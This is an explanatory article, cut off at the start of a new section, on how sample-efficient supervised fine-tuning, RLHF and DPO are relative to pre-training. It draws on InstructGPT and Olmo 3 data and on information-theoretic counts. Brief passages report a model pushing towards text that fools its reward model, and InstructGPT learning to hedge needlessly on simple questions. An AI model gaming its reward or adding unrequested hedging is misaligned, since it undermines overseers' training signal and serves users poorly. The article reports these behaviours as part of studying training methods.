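# Sample efficiency of supervised fine-tuning and learning from human preferences compared with pre-training

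## How the three kinds of training work and how to count their data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in stages, beginning with pre-training. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, in an enormous collection of text from the web, books and code. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more as a common amount. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to answer people.

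Post-training supplies that with far less data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model prompts paired with responses to imitate. In learning from human preferences, people compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the sort of response they chose. The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made it using about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 prompts with ranked responses (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

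Sample efficiency is the gain in a stated measure of performance per unit of training data. Whether post-training is more sample-efficient than pre-training depends on the unit and on what one considers the alternative to post-training, though the difference between thousands of prompts in post-training and trillions of tokens in pre-training suggests that it is.

### Next-token prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the actual token $y_t$ after the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. The pre-training loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which turns it into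 a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose the text is "People went to the moon" and the model gives "moon" a probability of one quarter after "People went to the". With logarithms to base 2, the loss on that token is 2 bits. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make "moon" more likely in this context. If its probability rises to one half, the loss falls to 1 bit. The probabilities of all candidate tokens add up to one, so the combined probability of the others falls. Pre-training repeats this on every token in the collection.

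A base model may respond to a request by continuing the text instead of answering. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a sensible prediction, because a line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of exercises. The loss rewards likely continuations, whether or not they answer the request.

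### Supervised fine-tuning

To change this, a person writes a good answer to the moon-landing prompt. Developers join prompt and answer into one sequence, with markers showing where each begins, and go on training with almost the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^\star$ the demonstrated response, $|y^\star|$ its length in tokens, and $y^\star_t$ its $t$-th token. The outer sum runs over all the pairs in the training set, and the inner sum runs over only the response tokens. The network still receives the prompt as context, but developers usually leave its tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write responses and not prompts. Lambert calls this practice prompt masking in *Lecture 2*.

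Apart from the masking, supervised fine-tuning differs from pre-training only in degree. Lambert gives a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) 10 to 100 times lower, and batches of perhaps 256 sequences, compared with 1,024 to 2,048 in pre-training. Developers can also train on a small dataset many times, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they made 16 passes over their demonstrations. Their model was overfitting after one pass, as measured by prediction loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes kept improving the ratings people gave its answers. The number of examples therefore doesn't measure the amount of training, which also depends on the number of passes.

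### Preference labels and the reward model

Choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one, which is slow. Lambert illustrates the choice with two responses to the same request. One begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969," and the other begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon." Both are true, but a labeller thinking of a six-year-old will presumably choose the second, and that choice is one preference label.

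A label attaches to a pair, while training needs a score for any single response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $i$'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ may be any number, yields

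$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, shortened to $r_w$ for the winner and $r_l$ for the loser. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning, and if one score is higher by 2, that response wins about 88% of the time.

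The reward model $r_\phi$ learns such scores. It is normally a language model itself, with weights $\phi$, whose final layer developers replace with one that outputs a single number. Its loss on one label is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model already scores the winner 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13, using the natural logarithm. If it scores the winner 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is larger.

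Reducing human judgement to one number loses information. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores reproduces their choices. The two-way label also loses information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) observes that it cannot record a tie or "slightly better".

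### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the labeller. The procedure draws a prompt, lets the current model write a complete response (a rollout), scores the rollout with the reward model, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. Left to itself this would push the model towards whatever strange text happens to fool the reward model, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

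$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over prompts and rollouts, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model, usually the SFT model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new model's responses of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model favours responses that were unlikely under the old one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

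This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the best possible model for a reward $r$ as

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Invented figures for the moon-landing prompt make the formula concrete. Let the starting model give the encyclopaedic answer 60% of the time, the child's version 30%, and a list of further requests 10%. Let their scores be 0, 2 and −2, and set $\beta$ to 1. The formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, by 7.4 and by 0.14, then rescales. The child's version ends up at about 78%, the encyclopaedic answer at 21% and the list below 1%. Halving $\beta$ would take the child's version to about 96%.

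The reward only multiplies the probability a response had before training, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero however high its score. Real networks give every string of tokens some tiny probability, so no response is impossible to reach, but very unlikely ones are hard to reach in practice. With $\beta$ at 1, a response that starts at one in a billion needs a reward about 21 points higher to become as likely as one that starts near certainty. It also has to appear in a rollout before its reward can have any effect.

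### Direct preference optimisation, and adapters

The same formula permits a shortcut. Turned around, it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, where only differences count. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore drop the separate reward model and train the language model on the labels directly, a method they named direct preference optimisation (DPO):

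$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q(y_w) - \beta \log q(y_l)\big)$$

Here $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has so far multiplied the probability of response $y$, and the other symbols are as above. Each step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

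In theory, RLHF and DPO can learn equally well from the same preference labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods share an optimum when the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences and optimisation is exact. It also shows that passing labels through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling rollouts creates none. In practice, RLHF still often works better. According to the paper, the best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, so the same labels go further when training first fits a reward model and then looks for a language model that scores well on it. Because sample efficiency can differ between methods even when the labels are the same, a label count has to be stated together with the method.

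Either kind of post-training can update all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. The most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes this as $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant.

### What each signal can change

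SFT raises the probability of the responses in its training data, token by token, even if the model would never have produced them. Training on rewards or preferences redistributes probability among responses that the model already produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference. The target was a single film quotation, and a program gave the reward by checking for the exact words. The paper reports how often each of several open-weight Qwen models produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

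Reinforcement learning raised one model's rate of producing the quotation from 3.52% to 99.9%. A model that began at 0.48% reached 10.0%, and one that began at 0.31% reached only 0.71%. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation before or after this training. SFT on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation raised its rate from 0.00% to 42.8%, which was high enough for reinforcement learning to then raise it to 100%.

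The result also depends on how attempts are rewarded, not only on the starting probability. When Clay and colleagues also rewarded near misses, scoring each attempt by how many edits separated it from the quotation, the model that had started at 0.48% reached nearly 50%. On one problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, right-or-wrong rewards raised a model from 3.92% to 10.2%, while partial credit for intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. These results cover only one sentence and one problem, and the partial credit was based on a known solution, so the reward supplied much of the answer. Still, they show that the obstacle is that training cannot reinforce outputs the model never produces, and that graded feedback gives it something to reinforce earlier. A reward model's score is also graded, so RLHF falls somewhere between right-or-wrong rewards and partial credit.

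DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, which can widen even while both become less likely and other responses gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem arose mainly when the model represented the two responses in a pair very similarly, and removing such pairs largely fixed it. A preference label therefore specifies only the order of two responses, while the model and the training method determine where the rest of the probability goes.

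### Token, example, label, bit

Tokens are the natural unit for pre-training data and also suit SFT, since both compute a loss on each token. SFT data can also be counted in examples, each a prompt with its demonstrated response, but the two counts can grow at very different rates. Lambert puts the SFT set of Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, at about a million prompts and 300 million tokens. About a year later, the reasoning set for its successor, Olmo 3, had about 20 billion tokens. Most of that growth came from the much longer responses used in SFT for reasoning models, which a count of examples would miss.

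Preference data is counted in labels, but this count can overstate how much information the data contains. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. Ranking $K$ responses produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise labels, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Their 33,000 prompts thus yielded between 198,000 and 1.2 million labels, depending on how many responses each labeller ranked. But the labels from one ranking are far from independent. If A beats B and B beats C, the label for A against C adds nothing. They found that shuffling the labels together as separate data points made the reward model overfit within a single pass.

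Data from the three kinds of training can, in principle, be compared in bits. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for roughly one in a thousand. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 65,536 possible tokens gets 16 bits from each token. The figure falls as the model improves, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3 bits per token for pre-training as a whole. At that rate, a demonstration of 40 tokens carries about 120 bits.

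One preference label carries at most one bit on average, since it has two possible values. In robotics, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) uses the same count and lists as a drawback that a person must watch two whole robot movements to provide that one bit. A label carries the full bit only when both outcomes were equally likely. If the reward model is already 88% confident which response will win, the label carries about half a bit on average. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 labels but carries at most $\log_2 9!$, or 18.5 bits, because it has $9!$ possible outcomes.

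Disagreement between people further reduces the information in each preference label. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they were all reporting a shared preference, each with the same independent chance of error, each label would be right about 84% of the time and carry roughly 0.36 bits about that preference on an evenly matched pair. The assumption is crude, since some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, but it shows how far below the one-bit maximum an ordinary label may fall. A right-or-wrong reward for a rollout also carries at most about one bit, and the exact amount depends on how often the model succeeds.

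The number of bits conveyed doesn't determine how much the result improves. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) illustrates this with the choice of a finished model. Picking one of eight trained versions conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but if one version is perfect and the others are poor, that choice determines whether the result is perfect or poor.

Bits also differ in how relevant they are to the task. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why a few steps of reinforcement learning can transform performance on a task, even though it extracts a tiny fraction of the information per token that pre-training does. It suggests that most pre-training bits are irrelevant to the task, such as those that record which of several equally good words an author chose, whereas the few bits in a reward are all about success. The essay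 calls itself speculative and reports no measurements. Its main evidence is that SFT on a model's own successful responses, which supplies a loss on every token, tends to do less well than rewards on the same kind of rollout. If the argument is right, the number of bits measures how much the data could convey, which is a poor guide to how much it helps.

### What to compare post-training with

Even with the unit settled, the comparison is difficult because post-training starts from a pre-trained model. The labeller who prefers the rocket story supplies one bit, but the model learned English, facts about the Apollo programme and something of how people talk to children during pre-training. The reward model also starts with this knowledge, since developers build it from a pre-trained language model. Dividing the final performance by the number of labels would therefore attribute to the labels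 what the model learned from trillions of pre-training tokens.

A fair test compares two ways of spending the next unit of data on the same base model. Let $S(n, x)$ be the score, on some fixed measure, of a model pre-trained on $n$ units of text and then post-trained on $x$ units. The two gains are

$$G_{\text{post}} = S(n, x) - S(n, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\text{pre}} = S(n + x, 0) - S(n, 0)$$

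In this marginal comparison, post-training is more sample-efficient at this point if $G_{\text{post}}$ is larger. The answer may change with $n$. For a network trained on almost no text, more text is surely more useful, since there are no good responses yet for a preference to select. Late in pre-training, however, 300 million more tokens of text, the size of Tülu 3's demonstration set, would lengthen a run of 5 trillion tokens by only 0.006%, which is unlikely to have a detectable effect on how well the model follows instructions.

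Much of the published evidence compares something other than the two gains. Ouyang and colleagues compared a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to a base model with 175 billion, and labellers preferred the smaller model's answers. This shows how post-training trades off against model size, but not how much the small model would have gained from more pre-training text. Other experiments compare a pre-trained model with a network trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data alone. They measure how much pre-training helps the training that follows, in effect comparing $S(n, x)$ with $S(0, x)$.

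Each kind of training's share of the total budget is an average over the whole of training, so by itself it also does not show what the next thousand examples of that kind would do. In 2022 OpenAI said its procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training and so had little capacity to teach new ones. This conclusion, which the small share makes plausible, is an early form of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

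The two gains are also less separate than the notation makes them look. More pre-training can leave a model's untrained answers no better and still make later post-training more productive, or it can do the reverse. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied the link through what they call coverage. For a source of good responses $\pi$ and a pre-trained model $\hat\pi$, they define

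$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the chance that the model gives a response drawn from the good source at most $1/N$ of the probability that the source gives it, so lower is better. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for success when sampling about $N$ responses and keeping the best. The theory is less complete for reinforcement learning, though the film-quotation experiment suggests the same.

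Pre-training loss is only loosely related to coverage, because the loss averages over everything the model might have to predict, while coverage depends on rare but good responses. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that prediction improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the best next-token predictor was not the best model to sample from. An extra billion tokens of text may therefore be worth more or less than $G_{\text{pre}}$ records, depending on whether those tokens make good answers common enough to be found in post-training. A complete accounting would also compare $S(n + x, z)$ with $S(n, z + x)$, where $z$ is the post-training the model will receive anyway.

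## InstructGPT: a small model with human feedback against a large one without it

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 as a base model, so its customers had to phrase their requests as text for it to continue. Someone who wanted a simple summary might write "My second grader asked me what this passage means," paste in the passage, and finish with the first words of an explanation. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people to be able to ask directly, so they applied a method that earlier researchers had used to train summarisation models to the range of requests customers made to GPT-3.

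Customers rarely sent GPT-3 direct requests, so about 40 contractors wrote prompts as well as answers. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on these, gave customers access to it in early 2021, and collected the prompts they typed into its test page. The table shows the resulting data and the compute each stage took for the largest model. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

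| Stage | Training data | What the labellers supplied | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | nothing | 3,640 |
| SFT | 12,725 prompts | a written response to each | 4.9 |
| Reward model | 33,207 prompts | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts | nothing | 60 |

SFT and reinforcement learning together took 1.8% of the compute of pre-training. Nearly all of that went into reinforcement learning, which used no new human judgements. The model wrote 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them. The number of demonstrations slightly overstates how much contractors wrote. For some instructions, a contractor wrote several questions with answers, and Ouyang and colleagues turned each set into several training examples, each asking for one of the answers and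 showing the others as context.

### How the labellers judged the models

The experiment covered models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had pre-trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the largest model had about 135 times the parameters and training compute of the smallest, but the same amount of text. Labellers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

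The researchers also compared InstructGPT with few-shot GPT-3, the same base model with introductory text placed before each request to steer it towards following instructions. InstructGPT won 71% of the time. Two of the researchers had found the text in a competition in which each spent an hour trying out openings. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 85% win rate against GPT-3 without this text corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 between the two models' scores, and 71% to a gap of about 0.9. Adding the text therefore roughly halved the gap without any training. This estimate is rough, because the win rates have margins of error of 3 and 4 percentage points and quality may not lie on a single scale. But GPT-3 could evidently already do a good part of what the labellers valued, so the 71% is a fairer measure of what the training added.

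The 1.3-billion-parameter model also beat few-shot GPT-3, but it learned from the scores of a reward model more than four times its size. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three model sizes. That reward model could draw on its own pre-training to generalise from the labellers' rankings. A reward model with only 1.3 billion parameters might have worked less well.

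Two other possible sources of bias had little effect. Most test prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, which might have disadvantaged GPT-3, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. The labellers might also have favoured a model trained on their own preferences, but a second group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

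Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on training with human feedback was more cost-effective than training larger models. They did not test pre-training on more text as an alternative, but more web pages probably would not have taught the small model to stop continuing lists of requests.

### How much information the labellers supplied

A ranking of four responses carries at most $\log_2 4!$, or 4.6 bits, and a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, as calculated earlier. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained at most 152,000 to 613,000 bits, depending on how many responses each one covered. That is 19 to 77 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

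The true figure is lower because labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs and some rankings were easy to predict, such as when one response ignored the question. Labellers could also declare ties, which allows more outcomes, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model.

The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for prompts the contractors had written and 88 tokens for prompts from customers, for a total of about 0.55 million tokens in the training set. At the rate of 3 bits per token used earlier for pre-training, that is about 1.7 million bits, between 3 and 11 times as much as the rankings could hold. The same rate gives about 0.9 trillion bits for the pre-training of GPT-3, so the demonstrations and rankings together contained less than three millionths as much information as the pre-training text.

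The rankings had a large effect for their size. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. One likely reason is that the rankings mostly compared responses sampled from the SFT models themselves, so each bit of information concerned a choice between responses the model might give, rather than incidental wording. However, this result doesn't cleanly compare rankings with demonstrations, because reinforcement learning also used about 12 times as much compute as SFT and started from a model that had already learned from demonstrations.

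A better-controlled comparison in the same work changed only the SFT data. FLAN and T0 are two large collections of public language tasks, such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 900,000 examples from each. The FLAN version won 30% of comparisons against the model trained on the 12,725 demonstrations, and the T0 version won 27%. The model trained on demonstrations used about a seventieth as many distinct examples as either of the others. Even counting repeats over its 16 passes, it processed fewer than a quarter as many examples.

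The explanation is that customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of their prompts. Classification and question answering, which dominate the public collections, made up about 18%. More of the public data would hardly have helped, since the reward model's score for the FLAN version stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. The gain per example thus depended heavily on how closely the examples matched the test, and the demonstrations had an advantage because they came partly from the same customers' use. LIMA, an experiment from 2023, tested whether 1,000 well-chosen examples would be enough.

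### Following instructions and having the ability

The labellers judged whether a response did what the user wanted, not whether the model could solve harder problems. Several of the improvements were in how the model used abilities it already had. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers to these tasks, compared with 41% of GPT-3's, across the three model sizes combined.

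On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 25% of answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 were both true and informative. Training on demonstrations alone raised the share to 27%, and it reached 69% for InstructGPT, which was also trained using labellers' rankings. But the rankings could hardly have taught the model the facts behind hundreds of unrelated questions.

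Responses to requests in other languages support the same conclusion. More than 96% of the post-training data was in English. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT must have learned its French in pre-training, and the English data had apparently taught it to carry out requests in other languages too. The transfer was incomplete, because InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English when the same request was in Swedish.

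The results on code were similar. When asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 responded in one sample with four multiple-choice options, though it did answer the question about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts as illustrations and didn't measure how often such transfer occurs. The examples do show elicitation in practice, because training turned an occasional behaviour into the usual one.

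InstructGPT also learned unwanted habits from the labels, such as hedging on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it output a statement that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

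### The alignment tax

After reinforcement learning, the models followed instructions better but did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability that results from making a model behave as intended. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. SQuAD v2 and DROP test question answering about a passage, and their F1 score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference answer. BLEU measures similar overlap for translations. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation from several options.

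| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict passages from GPT-3's original data, adding a term to the objective:

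$$\text{RLHF objective} \;+\; \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ is the pre-training data, $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a passage $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. Adding this term recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how labellers rated the model. Ouyang and colleagues call the models trained with it InstructGPT.

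A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model was not a substitute for mixing in pre-training passages. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty to 100 times its usual strength failed to restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply lowered the reward. The penalty only measures change on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect translation or reading comprehension when few of those prompts call for them. The pre-training passages exercise a much wider range of abilities.

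It is hard to tell how much of the alignment tax was lost ability. F1 penalises a correct answer written as a full sentence, which labellers may well like. Without worked examples to show the expected format, the repaired model still trailed GPT-3 by 4 points on SQuAD and 12 on DROP. With examples, these gaps mostly closed, which suggests a change of style. But the model trained by RLHF alone stayed 18 points behind on SQuAD even with examples, so it had probably lost some ability.

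The labellers' data was enough to change the model's behaviour, but preserving its other abilities took a lot of additional pre-training text, which any account of sample efficiency should include. The repair used eight pre-training passages for every response the model wrote, or about two million passages in all, and doubled the training time.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measures the effect of RLHF on ability more directly, by comparing GPT-4's base model with the version after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. A base model can answer such questions without having learned to converse. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, so RLHF barely changed ability on this measure, even though it turned a text predictor into a usable assistant. However, the exams tested mostly knowledge and short reasoning, and models at that time were not trained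 in long reasoning.

### Data proportions in a current open model

Post-training has since become much larger and now raises scores on tests of ability. Olmo 3 is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released its training data along with the model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics and code, a stage called midtraining, and then on 100 billion more to teach it to handle long documents. Post-training for the reasoning variant, Olmo 3 Think, used 2.25 million SFT examples, up to 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

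*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, or 0.75% of the roughly 6 trillion used in earlier training. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens, or 0.33% of 11.2 trillion. InstructGPT's demonstrations came to about 9 million tokens, counting all 16 passes over them, or 0.003% of GPT-3's pre-training. The share has grown more than a hundredfold, largely because the responses are longer. A demonstration for Olmo 3 Think runs to nearly 10,000 tokens of worked reasoning, while those for InstructGPT averaged fewer than 50.

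People wrote very little of this material. Other language models generated most of the demonstrations for Olmo 3 Think. For each preference pair, Ettinger and colleagues labeled a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, without asking anyone to compare them. The number of pairs therefore does not measure human effort, and each pair also reflects some of what the larger Qwen model learned in its own training.

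The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, which had a longer reinforcement learning run. MATH and AIME 2025 contain competition math problems. MMLU tests academic knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard tests several kinds of reasoning, IFBench tests following precise instructions, and PopQA tests recall of facts, many of them obscure.

| Test (%) | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
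|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| MMLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 77.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |

The rise on MATH from 43% to 96% looks far too large to be a matter of style, but the test conditions also changed. The base model had four worked examples and could write up to 1,024 tokens, while the post-trained models had no examples and could write up to 32,768. On MMLU, the base model chose directly among the options, while the later models reasoned first. Some of the gain therefore comes from the extra room to reason, though the base model would probably have used it poorly without training. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a variant that answers without long reasoning, scored 80.9% on MMLU, a gain over the base model less than half as large as the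 Think model's.

Further pre-training on selected text can produce similarly large gains. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 23.5 on mathematics tests after 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining on another 100 billion tokens, less than 2% more, raised the average to 59.8. A comparison between post-training and further pre-training therefore depends greatly on the text used for the further pre-training. The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also less clear than it was for GPT-3, because the midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

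The same responses can help or harm a model depending on the training method. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT and averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. When they continued SFT on the winning responses from the preference pairs, the average fell to 64.5, but when they used DPO to make the model prefer those responses to the losing ones, it rose to 72.9. They suggest that the winning responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped, but the model could still learn how to improve from the contrast with much worse responses.

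Training on a small dataset also took more compute, relative to pre-training, for Olmo 3 than for InstructGPT. To produce Olmo 3.1 Think, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using the same set of prompts. That is about a tenth of the GPU time used for all of pre-training, compared with less than 2% for InstructGPT's SFT and reinforcement learning combined. The extra training raised IFBench from 47.6% to 68.1% and AIME 2025 from 72.5% to 78.1%.

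Something like the alignment tax persists in the recall of facts. The Think model's PopQA score rose from 33.1% to 37.0% with DPO, then fell to 30.9% during reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score rose from 16.5% to 20.7%, then fell to 14.1%. Pairs of responses about mathematics, code and everyday requests are unlikely to have taught the models thousands of obscure facts, so the rises probably reflect better access to facts they had already stored. The later falls may reflect a loss of that access or actual forgetting, and we can't tell which from a test that scores only the final answer.

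## From English text to Python: what pre-training is worth in fine-tuning data

InstructGPT and Olmo 3 needed little post-training data relative to their pre-training data. But neither project trained a network on the post-training data alone, so neither shows how much pre-training reduced the need for post-training data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured this for a simpler task in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*: how much less Python code a model needs if it has already learned to predict English.

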